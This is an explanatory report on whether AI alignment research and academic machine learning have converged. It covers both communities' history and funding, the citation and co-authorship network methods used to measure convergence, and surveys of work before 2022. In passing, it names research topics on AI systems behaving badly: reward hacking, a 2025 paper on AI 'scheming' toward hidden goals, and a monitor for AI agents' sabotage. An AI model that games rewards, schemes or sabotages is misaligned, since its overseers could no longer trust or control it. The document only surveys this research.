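# Citation and co-authorship evidence on whether AI alignment and academic machine learning have merged

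## Which communities are in question, and what would it mean for them to converge?

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. For much of the field's history, two groups worked largely separately on alignment or closely related problems. One formed around the fear that very capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and it published mostly on its own forums and blogs. The other works mainly in universities, studies language, learning and the inner workings of neural networks, and publishes at peer-reviewed conferences.

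Since late 2022 both groups have spent much of their time on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether they have also become one research community is partly an empirical question, because papers list their authors, their references and where they were published. But no published study appears to have tracked citations between the two groups from before 2022 to after it, so most of the evidence is indirect.

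### The alignment community

The alignment community is the researchers who came to AI safety through concern about loss of control or catastrophe, and the organisations, fellowships, funders and forums around them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the community's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. It credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their worry into a technical agenda. That paper's five problems included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check.

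Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, giving alignment research a base in a university. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works on alignment, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the alignment community as "very fringe".

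*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023 as *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, gives the fullest social description of the AI safety community. They define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that such a community grew out of overlapping circles interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly now). They examined how it sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

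Ahmed and colleagues open with an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers from the forums. The student works at a technology company and still belongs to the community. Ahmed is openly critical of the people she studies, but they describe themselves in much the same terms. The team behind the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, wrote of an "interconnected community of Alignment researchers in industry, academia, and elsewhere". Ahmed and colleagues show how this community holds together, but they deliberately left neighbouring communities aside, so their study does not measure the community's distance from academic research.

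Online forums do much to hold the alignment community together. Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a forum that *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes as a primary hub for debate about alignment for over a decade. The LessWrong team launched the more selective Alignment Forum in 2018. By 2021, according to its guide for newcomers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts there, but only 50 to 100 members could post without review. To become a member, a candidate had to produce work that excited existing members; working on alignment professionally was not enough. A conference would instead use reviewers with no stake in the community. The founders chose a forum over a journal because it allowed immediate publication and let many readers rate quality.

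Money and training come through fairly few channels. The largest funder for which figures are at hand is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. It reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, also lists the UK government's AI Security Institute among the grantmakers. It advises newcomers to find a mentor through SPAR or MATS, fellowships that pair beginners with experienced researchers for a first project. MATS announced in *Summer 2026* that it planned that summer's programme for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest so far.

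Many of those mentors work at AI companies. DeepMind recruited people interested in alignment from the early 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their own teams. Others work at non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates the most advanced models. Staff move among all of these organisations. METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder came from OpenAI.

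### The academic fields

Academic machine learning (academic ML) is university-centred research published mainly at peer-reviewed conferences. Three of its fields matter most for the comparison.

Natural language processing (NLP) deals with software that handles human language. Its main meetings are those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including its annual conference and EMNLP. Reinforcement learning (RL) deals with systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. RL researchers publish mainly at the large general conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and have also had a dedicated Reinforcement Learning Conference since 2024. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, has no single main venue. Researchers who analyse language models have met since 2018 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop attached to NLP conferences, while a separate group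 working under the name mechanistic interpretability developed with close ties to the alignment community.

The two sides differ more clearly in whether they write up their work as papers at all than in whether they use preprints, since machine learning researchers of every kind now post papers online before review. In a 2023 forum post that Transformer quotes, Krueger listed the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for staying away from the usual venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

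The line between the communities doesn't follow the line between employers either. Krueger and Russell are professors, and both belong to the alignment community by any reasonable definition. Other academics took its money without joining it. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant. A study would count them as part of the alignment community if it sorted people by funder but not if it sorted them by conviction, and the amount of "contact" it found between the two sides would depend on that choice.

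### Why 2022 is the dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version of this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and those predictions serve as the reward for further training. ChatGPT interested researchers in several fields because it was a language system, an application of reinforcement learning, an opaque network to study, and an attempt to make a machine do what people want. Before its release, alignment researchers had often written about hypothetical future agents, which gave NLP researchers little to test.

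In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the release also made some sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned about AI's risks.

But other things also changed around 2022, so a rise in contact after that year would not show that ChatGPT caused it. Bankman-Fried's fund gave the community a lot of money that year and then collapsed with his company. DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their products and, as Transformer reported, tightened control over what staff could publish. The tighter control could hide collaboration, because a joint project that a company declines to publish leaves no paper to count. A flat count after 2022 would therefore not show that people had stopped talking.

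### Four things "convergence" can mean

People who say the two sides have converged may mean any of four developments. These often occur together, but none requires the others, as some invented cases show.

- *The same people work together.* An RL professor spends a sabbatical at an alignment non-profit and helps to write a proof about agents that accept being switched off. The result appears only on the Alignment Forum, refers only to earlier forum posts, and concerns a question nobody else in the professor's field is studying.
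- *Each side uses the other's results.* A non-profit wants to know whether its monitor catches sabotage by AI agents, and borrows a statistical test that NLP researchers designed for comparing translation systems. Translation researchers, for their part, adopt the non-profit's software for running experiments. Both cite what they borrow, but they never meet, and they publish on different subjects in different places.
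- *Both work on the same topics.* A university group and a team in Berkeley each investigate why chatbots flatter their users. The university group presents its paper at an ACL conference and the team posts its findings on LessWrong. Neither has heard of the other.
- *Both publish in the same venues.* An alignment team presents a method for detecting deceptive plans at NeurIPS. Along the corridor, an RL group shows a faster way to teach robots to walk. They share a conference badge and nothing else.

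The second case requires citations from each side. If alignment papers cite NLP papers but NLP papers never cite alignment papers, alignment is borrowing from NLP, which is ordinary and falls well short of a merger.

A co-authorship tie links two people whose names appear on the same paper. It is good evidence that they collaborated, but it does not show how much each contributed. Co-authorship data also omit advice, supervision and shared offices that did not lead to authorship.

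Researchers can combine the reference lists of many papers to trace whose results each group uses. A citation may credit earlier work, dispute it or be included only as a courtesy, so citation counts are a rough guide to influence.

### Bridging communities, worldviews and problems

A similar ambiguity arises in the debate between AI safety and AI ethics, the field that has concentrated on bias, injustice and other present harms of AI systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the tension between the two fields and distinguishes three senses of "bridging". One can bridge communities by forging institutional, social or epistemic links between them, worldviews by connecting the moral and political values that each group holds, or problems by identifying challenges that both groups face.

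Co-authorship between alignment and academic ML researchers is evidence that the two communities are connected, and shared topics are evidence that they work on the same problems. Citations fall somewhere between, since they link work by people who may never have met. Bibliographic data can't show whether worldviews have converged, because two people can write a paper on reward hacking together even if one expects AI to end humanity and the other dismisses the idea.

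Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied convergence in research problems, which reveals little about the people working on them. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The two collections grew more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics average. They warn that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform. Even without that effect, the comparison covers only subject matter, so it can't show whether safety researchers read ethics papers.

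Their safety collection also differs from the alignment community. They could find no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they extended an existing set of papers with work from 35 laboratories and other individual researchers, including university groups and Google Research. They left out blog posts because these usually lack usable metadata. The collection therefore includes a good deal of academic ML and omits much of what the alignment community wrote for itself.

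They also describe what they call compartmentalized coexistence, in which groups attend the same conferences but talk past one another, and one field "rediscovers" concepts from the other without citing it. This is a good reason to distrust shared venues as the only evidence of convergence.

### Who needs to know

Duplicated work is the most immediate worry. Some NLP researchers quoted in Transformer have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods. Reinvention wastes months and can bring back flaws that the original inventors had found. Citations are the natural place to look for such duplication, and more joint conferences would not by themselves prevent it.

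Quality control is harder to settle. Ahmed told Overthink that members post research on forums without peer review and build on one another's work very quickly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up her group's observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes explicit rules for documentation and verification so that outsiders can challenge its claims. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", the covert pursuit by an AI of goals its developers did not intend. According to that paper, claims of such behaviour come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors in a tight-knit community. Co-authorship data could test that description of the authors.

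Those who favor staying apart argue that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. The disagreement is over whether criticism from people who do not share the community's assumptions is worth the delay, and whether conferences still provide it.

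Funders have the most practical stake in whether the two communities have converged. A grant to an existing professor may achieve a lot if university groups already read and extend alignment research, but otherwise the money may do more in new institutes or in programmes that move researchers from one community to the other. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and an initial $10 million for an institute where the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its research has drawn more than 17,000 citations. That total does not show how many citations came from outside the alignment community, which a funder choosing between a fellowship and a university laboratory would want to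 know.

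## How can citation and co-authorship data show that two fields have merged?

A count of citations from outside a group means little by itself. If half of a group's citations come from outsiders, that is about what chance predicts for a group that writes half the papers in its area, but far fewer than chance predicts for a group that writes one in a hundred. Researchers therefore collect a set of papers, sort papers or authors into groups, link them by citation or co-authorship, measure how separate the groups are, and compare the result with what random linking would produce. Repeating the comparison for each year shows whether the groups are drawing together.

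### From papers to a network

Researchers first choose which papers to count. Most use the proceedings of major conferences, which databases record well. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, used 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They left out preprints, partly because many authors post a paper online while a conference is reviewing it, so the same work would be counted twice. But a corpus limited to conference papers misses the large amount of alignment work that appeared only as preprints or forum posts.

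The next step is to assign each paper to a field. Li and colleagues did this by venue, counting any paper at an ACL conference as NLP. That method doesn't work for alignment, which has no major conference of its own. Roytburg and Miller used vocabulary instead. They listed 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then kept the papers that contained at least one term and that a language model also classified as relevant. They scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched, so 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together.

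A paper's vocabulary shows what it is about, but not which community its writers belong to. An NLP professor who publishes on reward hacking would count as a safety researcher by vocabulary and as an academic by employer. Employers, fellowships and earlier publications are usually a better guide to community, but they take far more work to collect.

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a node, and a tie links any two who have written a paper together. In a citation network, each paper is a node, and an arrow runs from it to every paper it cites. Collecting the citations can take a lot of work. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey of methods for drawing findings from tables, tested whether 181 related works mainly cited others that used the same name for their task. Software extracted 8,473 references from the PDFs and matched their titles against the surveyed works.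 After 40 links that the software had missed were added, there were 999 citations within the collection. Nearly nine in ten references were to works outside the collection, so they could not be used to measure contact among the 181.

Long author lists can distort a co-authorship network. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties, so four authors produce 6 ties and a hundred produce 4,950. Li and colleagues found a computer vision paper from 2022 with a hundred authors. A single paper like this with authors from two communities could make them look closely connected, so some researchers give less weight to each tie from a long author list.

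### Measures of separation

A network of six people can show how the usual measures work. A, B and C belong to the alignment community, and D, E and F to academic ML. Each person has written a paper with the other two members of their own group, and C has also written one with D. The network therefore has seven co-authorship ties, six of them within groups.

**Homophily** is the share of ties that join members of the same group:

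$$H = \frac{\text{ties within groups}}{\text{all ties}} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 86\%$$

**Modularity** subtracts from that share the part that chance would produce. If $m$ is the total number of ties, $L_g$ the number of ties inside group $g$, and $d_g$ the sum of its members' individual tie counts, then

$$Q = \sum_g \left[\frac{L_g}{m} - \left(\frac{d_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

In the example each group has three internal ties and a total tie count of seven, so $Q = 2 \times (3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$. Zero would mean that the groups keep to themselves no more than chance predicts, and a negative value would mean that they collaborate with each other more than chance predicts. Researchers can also ignore the labels and use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest modularity. If the resulting clusters mix alignment and academic researchers freely, something other than those labels,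 perhaps topic or country, organises their collaboration.

**Shortest path length** is the smallest number of ties that connects two people. A reaches B in one step but needs three to reach F, by way of C and D. To measure the distance between groups, Roytburg and Miller take the average path between them and subtract the average path within them:

$$\Delta = \bar{\ell}_{AB} - \frac{\bar{\ell}_{AA} + \bar{\ell}_{BB}}{2}$$

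Here the bars stand for averages, and the subscripts for the groups at each end of the path. In the example, the average is 2.33 steps between groups and 1 within them, so the gap is 1.33. The calculation covers only pairs connected by some path. It leaves out researchers with no connection to the other group, so a badly split network can look closer than it is.

**Betweenness centrality** identifies the people on whom those paths depend. For a person $v$,

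$$b(v) = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\sigma_{ij}(v)}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths between two other people $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_{ij}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. C lies on the only shortest path for six of the ten pairs that the other five people form, so C scores 6, as does D. Everyone else scores 0.

*Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (2021) used betweenness to identify the 114 most central AI researchers, the top 0.1%. But someone with a high score may connect two clusters within the same field rather than two particular communities. Roytburg and Miller therefore count only the shortest paths that run from one group to the other, and measure the fraction that pass through a small set of leading authors. If that fraction is high, the connections between the groups could mostly disappear if a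 few of those authors left.

The **cross-citation ratio** does for citations what modularity does for ties. If papers in group $A$ make $C_A$ citations in total, $C_{AB}$ of them to group $B$, and $B$ supplies a share $p_B$ of the papers they could have cited, then

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{C_{AB}}{C_A \times p_B}$$

A ratio of 1 means that authors in $A$ cite $B$ as often as they would if they ignored group membership. The ratio from $B$ to $A$ can be quite different. Li and colleagues found that NLP's ratio towards machine learning rose from 0.6 in 2000–2004 to 1.1 in 2020–2024, while machine learning's ratio towards every other subfield was at most 0.3 over the whole period. On those figures, NLP drew heavily on machine learning but was cited relatively little in return.

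Researchers can calculate the expected number in more than one way. With a baseline based on paper counts, like the one above, a famous paper and an obscure one are treated as equally likely to be cited. A baseline based on the citations each group receives from everybody adjusts for fame, so if all of AI starts citing machine learning more, NLP's extra citations to it no longer look unusual. Li and colleagues describe the method based on citation totals, but their formula uses paper counts. The rise they report from 0.6 to 1.1 may therefore reflect the general popularity of machine learning papers as well as a change in NLP.

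### What would chance produce?

Whether a homophily of 86% is high depends on the sizes of the groups. If 95% of researchers belonged to one group, random pairing alone would put about 90% of ties within groups. Null models, which are randomised versions of the network, give the share of within-group ties to expect by chance.

One common null model keeps the network fixed and reassigns the group labels at random. In the six-person example, there are 20 ways to label three people "alignment" and three "academic", and on average 40% of ties fall within groups. Only 2 of the 20 ways reach 86%, so the probability of getting a figure that high by chance is 10%. Even a sharply divided network of six people is therefore too small to prove much.

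The other common null model keeps the labels and rewires the ties. For example, swapping the ends of the ties A–B and D–E gives A–E and B–D. Everybody has as many co-authors as before, but the number of ties within groups drops from six to four. After many such swaps, the network is random except for how many ties each person has.

Both common tests can mislead. Shuffling labels does not account for the possibility that one group has more co-authors per person, which raises the number of ties within that group even if its members have no preference for working with each other. Rewiring corrects for this, but it breaks up the bundles of ties that every multi-author paper creates, which makes chance variation look smaller than it is. Moving authors between papers while keeping each paper's number of authors the same would avoid this problem. Roytburg and Miller ran both tests, with 1,000 random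 versions for each.

The choice of test can change a finding. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) looked for homophily by race and gender among computer scientists, using a permutation test that accounted for each person's number of ties. It did not find the pattern reported in some earlier studies, that men but not women favoured collaborators of their own gender. The earlier studies may have lacked a proper control for network structure, or computer science may differ from the fields they covered.

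Researchers often report the comparison as a z-score, which is the observed value minus the average of the random versions, divided by their standard deviation. It shows how unlikely the result would be by chance, but not how strong the preference is. Suppose chance predicts 100 joint papers, with a standard deviation of 10, and the groups write 80. The z-score is −2. If chance predicts 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100, and they write 8,000, the z-score is −20, although in both cases they collaborate at 80% of the expected rate. In a field that grows as fast as AI, z-scores can become more extreme every year without any change in behaviour, so a study over time should also report the ratio of observed to expected values.

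### Why raw shares mislead

Growth causes an even simpler error when a study reports only percentages. For example, alignment papers might make up 10% of the literature available to cite and receive 60% of the references in alignment papers. If they later make up 20% of the literature and still receive 60% of the references, they have gone from being cited at six times their share of the literature to three times, but the reported percentage hasn't changed.

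| Where alignment papers' references go | Share of citable papers | Share of references | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one: alignment work | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Year one: academic ML | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Later: alignment work | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Later: academic ML | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |

Alignment authors still gave 60% of their references to alignment work, even though they had twice as much of it to choose from. Their preference for their own field, as measured by the ratio, therefore halved. The 60% alone does not show this change.

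The ratio towards academic ML has hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.5, partly because a group with 90% of the literature can never have a ratio above 1.11. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a fairer measure. By that measure, alignment authors were 13.5 times as likely to cite a given alignment paper as a given academic paper in year one, and 6 times as likely later.

The share of citations going to a field can also rise more slowly than the field's share of the literature. Suppose academic papers double the share of their references that goes to alignment work, from 1% to 2%, while alignment's share of the literature grows from 2% to 8%. The raw figure suggests that academics are taking more interest, but the ratio of the two shares has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Something similar has happened to AI research as a whole. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs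 in artificial intelligence research*, found that other fields, including the social sciences, did not cite AI in proportion to its growing output.

The answer also depends on which papers count as citable. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability research has influenced NLP, cites evidence that most of the papers NLP researchers cite are no more than five years old. Alignment papers are recent on average. If they made up 2% of all machine learning papers but 8% of those from the past five years, and academics gave them 4% of their references, the ratio would be 2 counting all papers and 0.5 counting only those from the past five years. The five-year count is closer to the set of papers authors choose from.

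Subject matter is harder to account for. Researchers cite work on their own problem, so if only the alignment community writes about a problem, its papers on that problem will cite the alignment community because of specialisation rather than insularity. Comparing papers from both fields on the same task is a cleaner test, and *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* does this on a small scale.

### How AI research in China and the United States drew apart

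Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, applied nearly the whole procedure to countries. They used almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.2 million papers from outside AI that cited them. For each year, they built one network linking countries whose researchers had written papers together and another linking countries whose papers had cited each other.

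Raw counts of co-authored papers don't show how large a share of each partner's collaborations those papers make up. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with researchers in Italy and only 52 with researchers in Tunisia, but those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's.

Gallo and colleagues used a null model to generate 500 random networks for each year. On average, these networks preserved each country's number of partners and its total volume of collaboration or citation, and randomized everything else. The researchers then calculated a z-score for every pair of countries and tracked it from 2000 to 2021.

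Since 2008, China and the United States have had more joint papers and mutual citations than any other pair of countries, and both counts have kept rising. But the counts expected from the two countries' overall activity were higher and rose faster, so the two countries became less connected relative to chance. Joint papers and citations between alignment and academic ML could easily follow the same pattern, since both fields have grown quickly since 2022.

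Gallo and colleagues also tracked co-authorship and citation separately, and found that the two don't always change together. Some pairs of countries grew closer on both measures, and some grew apart on both. In other pairs, citation links strengthened while collaboration weakened, as one would expect if researchers kept reading each other's work without writing papers together.

They repeated the analysis with two other null models, including a form of rewiring that preserves each country's totals exactly. The main results held, but a few countries changed category. Australia, for example, had appeared to converge only with China and now also converged with the United States.

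A study that used this design for alignment would have to count the citations in each direction separately. Gallo and colleagues added them together, so their measure of "knowledge exchange" can't separate mutual influence from one-way borrowing. The study would also need another way to label papers, because most papers give the authors' institutions, which makes countries easier to label than research communities.

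### Did cognitive science become one field?

Cognitive science began in the mid-twentieth century as a joint effort by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others to explain the mind. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested whether it had become a single coherent field. They examined the affiliations of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, citations between that journal and others in 2000, 2007 and 2014, the subjects of cognitive science faculty's doctorates, and undergraduate curricula in North America.

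"What happened to cognitive science?" (Núñez et al., 2019) concluded that cognitive science had failed to integrate. Psychology had largely taken over the field's publications, and universities did not agree on what to teach. The evidence on teaching is a useful addition to the bibliographic evidence, since shared textbooks and degree courses also hold a field together.

The replies show how much such a verdict depends on method. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, accepted that psychology dominated but objected to how Núñez and colleagues had grouped journals. Their technique, hierarchical clustering, joins the most similar journals first and then joins the resulting clusters until they form a single tree. Each journal has only one place on the tree, so a journal with equally strong links to psychology, linguistics and computer science, as an interdisciplinary journal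 should have, must still end up on one branch. Most of the journals' authors had trained in psychology and so were likely to cite it, which pulled the journals towards the psychology branch.

Schunn interpreted the same diagrams as evidence of progress because, between 2000 and 2014, the core cognitive science journals had formed a tighter cluster and moved further from the traditional journals of cognitive psychology. A similar dispute could arise over alignment, which is far smaller than academic ML. A method that assigns every paper to a single branch might make it look as if ML had absorbed alignment, even if alignment papers still cited one another far more than chance predicts.

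Other critics disputed the standard of success. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, agreed that psychology had too much weight but denied that the founders had ever aimed at a single cohesive theory. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argued that the negative verdict came from criteria that did not fit the field, which they considered thriving. The participants largely agreed that psychology was dominant, but they had never agreed on what an integrated field should look like, and they discussed that question only after they knew the results.

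### What each outcome would predict

The predictions for alignment and academic ML can still be set out first. The table covers four outcomes, and "ratio" means the cross-citation ratio rather than a raw share. One-way borrowing can run in either direction, but the table assumes that alignment researchers borrow from academic ML. Relabelling means that academics adopt alignment vocabulary for work they would have done anyway.

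| Outcome | Co-authorship | Alignment papers citing academic ML | Academic papers citing alignment work | Venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Homophily falls towards the random level, through many different authors | Ratio rises | Ratio rises | Both sides publish in the same places |
| One-way borrowing | Little change | Ratio rises | Ratio stays low | Little change, or alignment researchers move to academic conferences |
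| Relabelling | Academics keep their old co-authors | Little change | Ratio stays low, even in papers that use alignment terms | Safety papers multiply at academic conferences |
| Continued separation | Homophily stays well above the random level | Ratio stays low | Ratio stays low | Separate, or shared without mutual citation |

Any of the four outcomes could produce shared venues, so citations in both directions do most to separate merger from the alternatives.

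Relabelling is easy to mistake for a merger. If a study sorts papers by vocabulary, an academic who starts writing "alignment" in abstracts is counted in the alignment group, along with their existing links to academic co-authors and references. The two groups then appear to mix, even though no one has begun working with or citing anyone new. A safer method is to assign researchers to a group by what they published and where they worked before 2022, and keep those labels fixed. Students who entered later would need another rule, such as the affiliation on their first paper.

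Two research communities can use the same name for their work without having fully merged. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that academic NLP researchers increasingly adopted the term "mechanistic interpretability", but that the shared name had not fully unified the two interpretability communities. Counts of papers on a topic are also inconclusive. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on LessWrong, reports that the number of RLHF papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and interprets this as the absorption of RLHF into mainstream machine learning. That interpretation may well be right, but the count would look the same if academics had adopted the method and ignored the rest of alignment research.

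The table lists rising ratios, rather than ratios of 1, because even neighbouring academic fields fall short of 1. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, compared citations among NLP, machine learning and computer vision papers. In 2022–2024 each field cited itself about 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as expected by chance, and machine learning papers cited NLP at only 0.38 times the expected rate. Yet few people would call machine learning and NLP unrelated. If academic ML cited alignment work at a similar rate, alignment would look like an ordinary specialised neighbouring field.

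However, such benchmarks must come from the same corpus, because a field's maximum ratio towards itself depends on its share of the papers. NLP makes up 41% of the papers in Muntakim and colleagues' collection, so its ratio towards itself, which is 2.0, could not go much above 2.4. In Li and colleagues' collection, NLP makes up only 7% of the papers, so the maximum is several times higher, and the ratio is 4.6. The difference between the two ratios therefore does not show that the studies disagree about how inward-looking NLP is.

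Muntakim and colleagues also found that actual citations crossed between fields 35% to 100% more often than links they had inferred largely from text similarity. Vision papers cited machine learning 1.12 times as often as expected by chance, which contradicts their conclusion that citations between every pair of fields fall below the chance level. That conclusion holds only for the inferred links. Text similarity is therefore a poor substitute for reference lists when measuring who uses whose work.

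### Which designs have researchers applied to alignment?

Venue counts are the most common measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measured the share of safety and ethics research among 69,290 papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, and others have counted safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the texts of safety and ethics papers year by year.

Roytburg and Miller come closest to the full co-authorship design, with both null models, but they compared safety with ethics rather than alignment with academic ML. They found that about 83% of co-authorship ties were within one of the two groups, for 2020 to 2025 as a whole. They chose not to use citations because they regard them as a noisy signal of how researchers receive each other's work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) nevertheless cites their study as evidence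 of "citation homophily", which they did not measure.

The closest work to a yearly study of cross-citation covers two narrow topics. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) compared papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with papers on the evaluation metrics that NLP researchers use to judge generated text. For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per topic and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words that indicated either topic, such as "reward" or "metric". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one topic to the other, and the pattern was stable. Gehrmann concluded that the fields were largely separate.

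These are raw shares, not adjusted for the citations expected by chance, and the literature on reward models grew very fast during those years. If metrics papers gave reward models a constant share of their references while the number of reward-model papers multiplied, the ratio of actual to expected citations fell. The same would be true if reward-model papers gave a constant share of their references to their own topic. The low level of cross-citation is good evidence that the two literatures were far apart, but the flat trend can't show that the distance stayed the same.

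No study yet appears to have counted citations in each direction between the alignment community and academic ML, year by year from before 2022, and compared the counts with those expected by chance. Li and colleagues and Muntakim and colleagues have applied this kind of measure to AI's established subfields, but neither study treats alignment as a group. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 project that classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, lists citation networks as future work and suggests checking whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones.

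## How connected were the communities before 2022?

Before ChatGPT, alignment research already overlapped with reinforcement learning, mostly through a few professors at Berkeley. Its links with NLP were weak, and its theorists had little contact even with other alignment researchers. These conclusions rest on surveys of the literature from 2020 to 2022. None of the surveys was designed to measure contact between the two communities, and their results depend heavily on which papers they included.

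### Forum theory and applied papers

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, June 2022) is the most detailed survey. It analysed 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv. The researchers used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, much as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later did. An algorithm then sorted the texts into five groups, placing each text in the group whose average it most resembled. The researchers chose five because adding more groups improved the fit only slightly.

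They named the groups after skimming the articles and checking who wrote most of them. "Agent alignment" covers systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement. "Tool alignment" covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. "Value alignment" is about learning what people prefer, and "alignment foundations" is about basic concepts and formal theory. The fifth group is AI governance.

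Most work on alignment theory, or "foundations", appeared on the Alignment Forum, so an academic who read only papers would have missed it. Applied work tended to appear on arXiv. The foundations work included most of the field's seminal texts, but a comparatively small group wrote much of it, and it was largely disconnected from the research on agents and tools.

Some of this split may come from the method. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the different formats of forum posts and papers can affect the numbers assigned to them. The gap between theory and applied work on agents also narrowed somewhat when the researchers later added more arXiv papers.

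### The Berkeley professors

The most prolific authors in the agent alignment group were Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all Berkeley professors with careers in reinforcement learning or robotics. If they count as alignment researchers, the two communities shared some of their leading members well before 2022.

Money from the alignment side helped to bring this about. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made a grant of $5.6 million over five years to launch Russell's centre (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley Center for Human Compatible AI 2016*). In October 2017 it gave $1.45 million for a project led by Levine and Dragan, who would each spend about 20% of their time on it, with help from four graduate students (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*). Open Philanthropy hoped to encourage top researchers to work on alignment and so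 create a path into the field for younger ones. In 2018 it recommended another $1.1 million for Abbeel and his colleague Aviv Tamar (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*).

A professor who commits a fifth of their time still has most of the week for other research. Counting papers also favours the heads of large laboratories, whose names usually go on their students' work. Kirchner and colleagues grouped texts by subject, so Levine and a forum author could be in the same group without having cited each other. Four professors at one university are limited evidence for conclusions about reinforcement learning as a whole.

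### How a paper got onto the list

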